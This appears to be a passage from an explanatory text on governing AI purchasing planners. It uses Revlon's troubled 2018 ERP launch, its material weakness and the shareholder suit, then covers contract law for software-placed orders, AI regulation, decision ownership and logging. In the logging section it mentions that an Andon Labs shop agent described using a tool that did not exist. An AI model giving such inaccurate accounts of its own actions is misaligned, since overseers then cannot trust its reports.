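In 2014 Revlon decided to replace its 21 ERP systems with a single one from SAP. It later planned to copy the set-up of a newly acquired subsidiary that already used SAP. The team of about 100 had never applied the software to factories as large and complex as Revlon's. Tests at the plant in Oxford, North Carolina, went badly, and Revlon postponed the launch four times. Managers considered a fifth delay but went ahead on 1 February 2018.

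Revlon was therefore more willing to wait than Target Canada had been. But a delay helps only if the company uses it to fix what failed and retest. The shareholders say the problems continued through all four delays.

According to the complaint, the warehouse and production software were not properly connected, and Revlon had not trained its employees enough to sort out the resulting problems. Orders went unfilled, items went missing during production, and the plant fell two months behind.

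Revlon's *10-K*, its annual report to the American securities regulator, estimates that the launch reduced net sales in 2018 by about $64 million. Revlon also spent $53.6 million, mainly on restoring service to customers. Its total sales fell by $129.2 million that year, so by Revlon's estimate the launch explains about half of the decline.

Most of this damage came after the factory had recovered. In May 2018, executives told investors that the launch had cost about $20 million in sales and $10 million in extra charges during the first quarter, and that production had returned to normal by early April. The other $44 million in lost sales and $43.6 million in charges came in the next nine months, when the plant was working normally almost throughout, so a manager who watched only its output would have missed them. Revlon had to rebuild the stock it had run down, and at the end of December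 it was still refilling retailers' inventories, especially abroad.

### A weakness without a known error

On 18 March 2019, Revlon announced in *Operating Income Growth Continued in the Fourth Quarter* (2019) that it needed more time to finish assessing its financial controls and expected to report a material weakness. A material weakness is a flaw in a company's controls that creates a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent, or detect in time, a misstatement in its accounts large enough to matter to investors.

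Ten days later, Revlon's *Form 10-K* listed three deficiencies. The company had not properly assessed the risks that the new ERP system posed to its financial controls. It had too few trained people who understood their responsibilities for those controls and were held accountable for them. As a result, it lacked effective checks on how it recorded stock, sales, the cost of goods and the money customers owed it.

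Based on extra reviews, Revlon reported that the control failure had not led to a material misstatement in its 2018 accounts. Its auditor, KPMG, still issued an adverse report on the controls. Both findings can be true, because extra work can make one year's accounts correct without giving the company a reliable way to catch errors the next year.

Revlon knew about the unfilled orders within weeks, but it stated in its reports for the first three quarters of 2018 that the launch had not materially affected its financial controls. Management identified the weakness only during the annual assessment, at least eleven months after the launch. Nobody outside the company notices a missing reconciliation and complains, as customers do when an order fails to arrive. A company that introduces a planner should therefore test its controls before the launch and again in the first few weeks.

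### How a planner can create a material weakness

The planner's stock records also feed the accounts:

cost of goods sold = opening stock + purchases − closing stock

If the chain of kitchen shops still counts 200 ruined water filters that cost $20 each, it overstates its closing stock by $4,000. This makes its cost of goods sold $4,000 too low and its profit before tax $4,000 too high. The error hardly matters for one product, but if a faulty data connection causes the same error in 1,000 products, the chain overstates its profit by $4 million.

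An inflated forecast can do more damage, because it may hide the surplus it has caused. Suppose the chain ends the summer with the 650 surplus fans from the earlier example, on which it will lose $7,800. Its accountants should reduce the fans' value by that amount, but to do so they must estimate how many will still sell at full price. The planner's forecast is the obvious source for that estimate. If that forecast led the chain to buy too many fans, it may also show that all 650 will sell, so the accountants should compare it with recent sales or make their own estimate.

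Revlon's description of internal control also includes reasonable assurance that the company spends money only as its management and directors have authorised. A buyer can authorise one order at a time, but with an autonomous planner, managers have to authorise a range of orders in advance, through guardrails such as spending limits. If a programmer can raise a limit from $5,000 to $50,000 without asking anyone, the control is weak even if the planner has never placed a bad order. Whether an auditor would call this a material weakness depends on how much money is at stake and on what other checks would catch the error, such as a weekly review of large invoices.

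Revlon's repair plan included better sign-off procedures for new software, more training and staff, and clearer individual responsibilities. Revlon also promised controls to ensure that people doing manual checks had complete and accurate information. Such controls apply directly to AI planners, because a buyer can't spot orders missing from the review list, however carefully they read it.

### The shareholders' lawsuit

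Revlon's shares fell about 6.9% when it announced the delay to its annual report and 6.4% on the day it filed the report. The shareholders claimed that the company and eight current and former executives had misled them about the risks of the launch, its consequences and the financial controls.

Kovner dismissed the suit in September 2020. Revlon had warned before the launch that the new system might prevent it from filling orders and disrupt its internal controls, and it had disclosed the trouble afterwards. The complaint alleged that Christopher Peterson, then the chief operating officer, had attended weekly meetings about failed test runs and low readiness ratings. Kovner found that this did not contradict the public warnings, even if it was true. She also found that the shareholders had not shown that any executive knew about the control weakness while the company was describing its controls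 as effective.

The shareholders had to show an intent to deceive, or recklessness, and poor judgement falls short of both, so the ruling does not mean that Revlon managed the launch well. The judge let the shareholders ask to file an improved complaint within 21 days. Law360's case page, *Lachman v. Revlon, Inc. et al* (2019), lists no coverage after the dismissal, which suggests but doesn't prove that the suit ended there.

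### When software's order binds the company

In the United States, the starting point for deciding whether a supplier can insist on payment for a mistaken order is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that almost every state has adopted. It applies when both sides have agreed to deal electronically. It defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond to one without a person reviewing it, which covers both an old reordering rule and a language-model agent. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody at either company knew about the order.

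The Act leaves in place the ordinary contract-law requirement that one side make an offer and the other accept it. A purchase order is usually an offer, which the supplier can accept by confirming it or, in many cases, by shipping the goods. A longer-term agreement between the companies may set different rules.

The Act's provisions on errors offer a company limited protection. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's software can sometimes undo it, if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must report the mistake promptly and must not have benefited from the goods. A buyer who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a supplier's website might qualify. If a company's own planner orders 1,000 instead of 100, the company would not qualify, because no individual made the error.

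Another provision applies when the two companies have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. If the buyer follows the procedure but the supplier skips a check that would have caught the error, the buyer can avoid the effect of the mistaken message. But the provision concerns errors in transmission between the companies, so it may not help if the planner correctly transmitted a quantity it had calculated from a bad forecast.

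UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's actions are generally attributed to the party that uses the system to take them. A surprising result alone does not change this. In extreme cases, however, a supplier can't rely on an order that the buyer could not reasonably have expected, if the supplier knew or should have known this.

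That exception is narrow. The chain normally orders about 100 water filters a day, so an order for a million should make any supplier suspicious. But an order for 1,150, like the one that followed the faulty forecast, could be for a promotion or new shops. The supplier has little reason to doubt it, so the chain probably has to honour it.

### Cancelling a mistaken order

Once the supplier has accepted an order, cancelling it is a compensating action that usually needs the supplier's consent, unless the supply agreement gives the buyer a right to cancel. A buyer who refuses the delivery without that consent or right may owe damages.

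A company can improve its position by agreeing terms with its suppliers before the planner goes live. For the filters, the chain might ask for these:

- Any order above 500 filters becomes binding only after a named buyer confirms it.
- The chain can cancel without charge until production starts.
- After that, it pays for materials the supplier can't use elsewhere, up to an agreed maximum.
- Both companies name someone who can stop an order at any hour.

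The first term would have held the mistaken order for 1,150 but let through the order for 320 that followed a real 10% rise in demand. It also works when the chain's own limits fail, because another company makes the check. The supplier gives up some certainty, so it may want something in return, such as a minimum annual volume of business.

Insurance is unlikely to cover much of the remaining loss. Marks & Spencer received its insurance payment after an attack by outsiders, whereas a planner that buys too many filters causes an ordinary trading loss. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injury to other people and damage to their property, so they would not normally pay for surplus stock even without the exclusion. The exclusion could matter if an agent ordered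 the wrong cleaning chemical and it injured a customer. A company should ask its insurer to confirm in writing how it would treat such a claim, and should not assume that its policy covers a formula and a language model in the same way.

### AI rules and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems used for recruitment, credit scoring and policing, but not ordinary supply planning, whether the planner uses a formula or a language model.

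A planner can fall under the high-risk list if a company gives it other work. One that also assigns shifts to warehouse staff based on their behaviour or personal traits would probably count as high-risk, because the list includes managing workers. Software that acts as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity could also count. A company should therefore repeat the classification whenever it gives the planner new duties.

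Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, so the article does not yet bind even the systems it covers, but it is still a useful test for an ordinary AI planner.

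Singapore published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises companies to limit what an agent can do and which tools and data it can access, and to decide in advance where a person must give approval. It also recommends testing agents before deployment, introducing them gradually and monitoring them afterwards. The earlier failures suggest the same precautions. But a general framework can't specify which orders need approval, because that depends on how much a mistake would cost and how long the supplier would let the company cancel.

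### Who owns which decision

Naming one person as responsible for "the AI" is too vague, because the planner's orders depend on settings, limits and supplier terms that different people control. A company could divide them like this:

| Decision | Owner, who approves changes | Who carries out the changes |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk of running out to accept | The buying manager for that product group | A planning analyst |
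| How much the planner may spend | The finance chief | The ERP administrator |
| Which version of the planner is live | The head of supply planning | The software team |
| When orders become binding and how to cancel them | The purchasing director | The supplier's buyer |
| Whether to restart after a stop | The head of supply planning | The employee on duty |

The people who change the planner should not also decide how much authority it has. A programmer who wants fewer interruptions has a reason to raise the limit that causes them, much as Target Canada's analysts had a reason to switch off replenishment. A planning team of four can't assign every role to a different person, but the company's finance chief can still approve the limits.

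With this separation, the shelf may stay empty if a limit blocks an urgent order on a Saturday while the finance chief is away. Authorizing a deputy to approve a single order, but not to change the limit, solves most of that problem.

### What the log has to contain

When the planner orders 107 filters, the log should show the forecast, stock figures, lead time and safety stock as well as the quantity, so that anyone can repeat the calculation. If the log lists 290 filters on hand but the chain had only 90, the reviewer can see that the planner calculated correctly from a wrong stock record.

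Each entry also needs the version of the planner, the limits in force, any override and the name of the person who made it. If the company later discovers that a version misread case sizes, it can then list every order that version placed instead of examining all the orders from that period. At five kilobytes an order, records of 1,500 orders a day take up less than three gigabytes a year, so storage is not an obstacle.

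Language-model agents need fuller logs because running the same request again may produce a different order. The company should keep the instructions, the data the model received, each action it took in other software, and the final order. The model's own explanation is also worth keeping, but it is weak evidence of what happened. For example, one of Andon Labs' shop agents described using a tool that did not exist.

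The planner should be able to add entries to the log but not change or delete them. Somebody also has to check the log against suppliers' records, because missing orders can't be found by reading the log alone. If the log shows 1,500 orders for Tuesday and suppliers received 1,512, twelve orders went out without a record.

### Blame without control

One objection to naming an owner is that the head of supply planning can't follow 1,500 orders a day, let alone 50,000. When one goes wrong, the company can blame her for a decision she never saw, while the senior managers who wanted the AI planner escape criticism.

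The objection is right about individual orders. Nobody should be held accountable for an order unless they had the time and information to judge it. This still applies when a buyer has an approval button but only 2.4 seconds per order.

But the head of supply planning can control the conditions under which the planner works. She can refuse a new version that has not passed its tests, exclude difficult products, and stop the planner when there are too many exceptions. It is fair to check the logs to see whether she did these things. If an order goes wrong despite sensible limits and adequate tests, the company should bear the loss as a cost of using the planner.

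This answer works only if the owner has real authority. Revlon's filing described a shortage of people who both understood their duties and were held accountable for them, so accountability alone would not have repaired its controls. An owner also needs training, access to the records, and the right to stop the planner without first having to persuade the person who bought it.

She also needs enough staff. If she asks for 11 people to review alerts and her manager gives her six, the log should record that decision too, with the manager's name.
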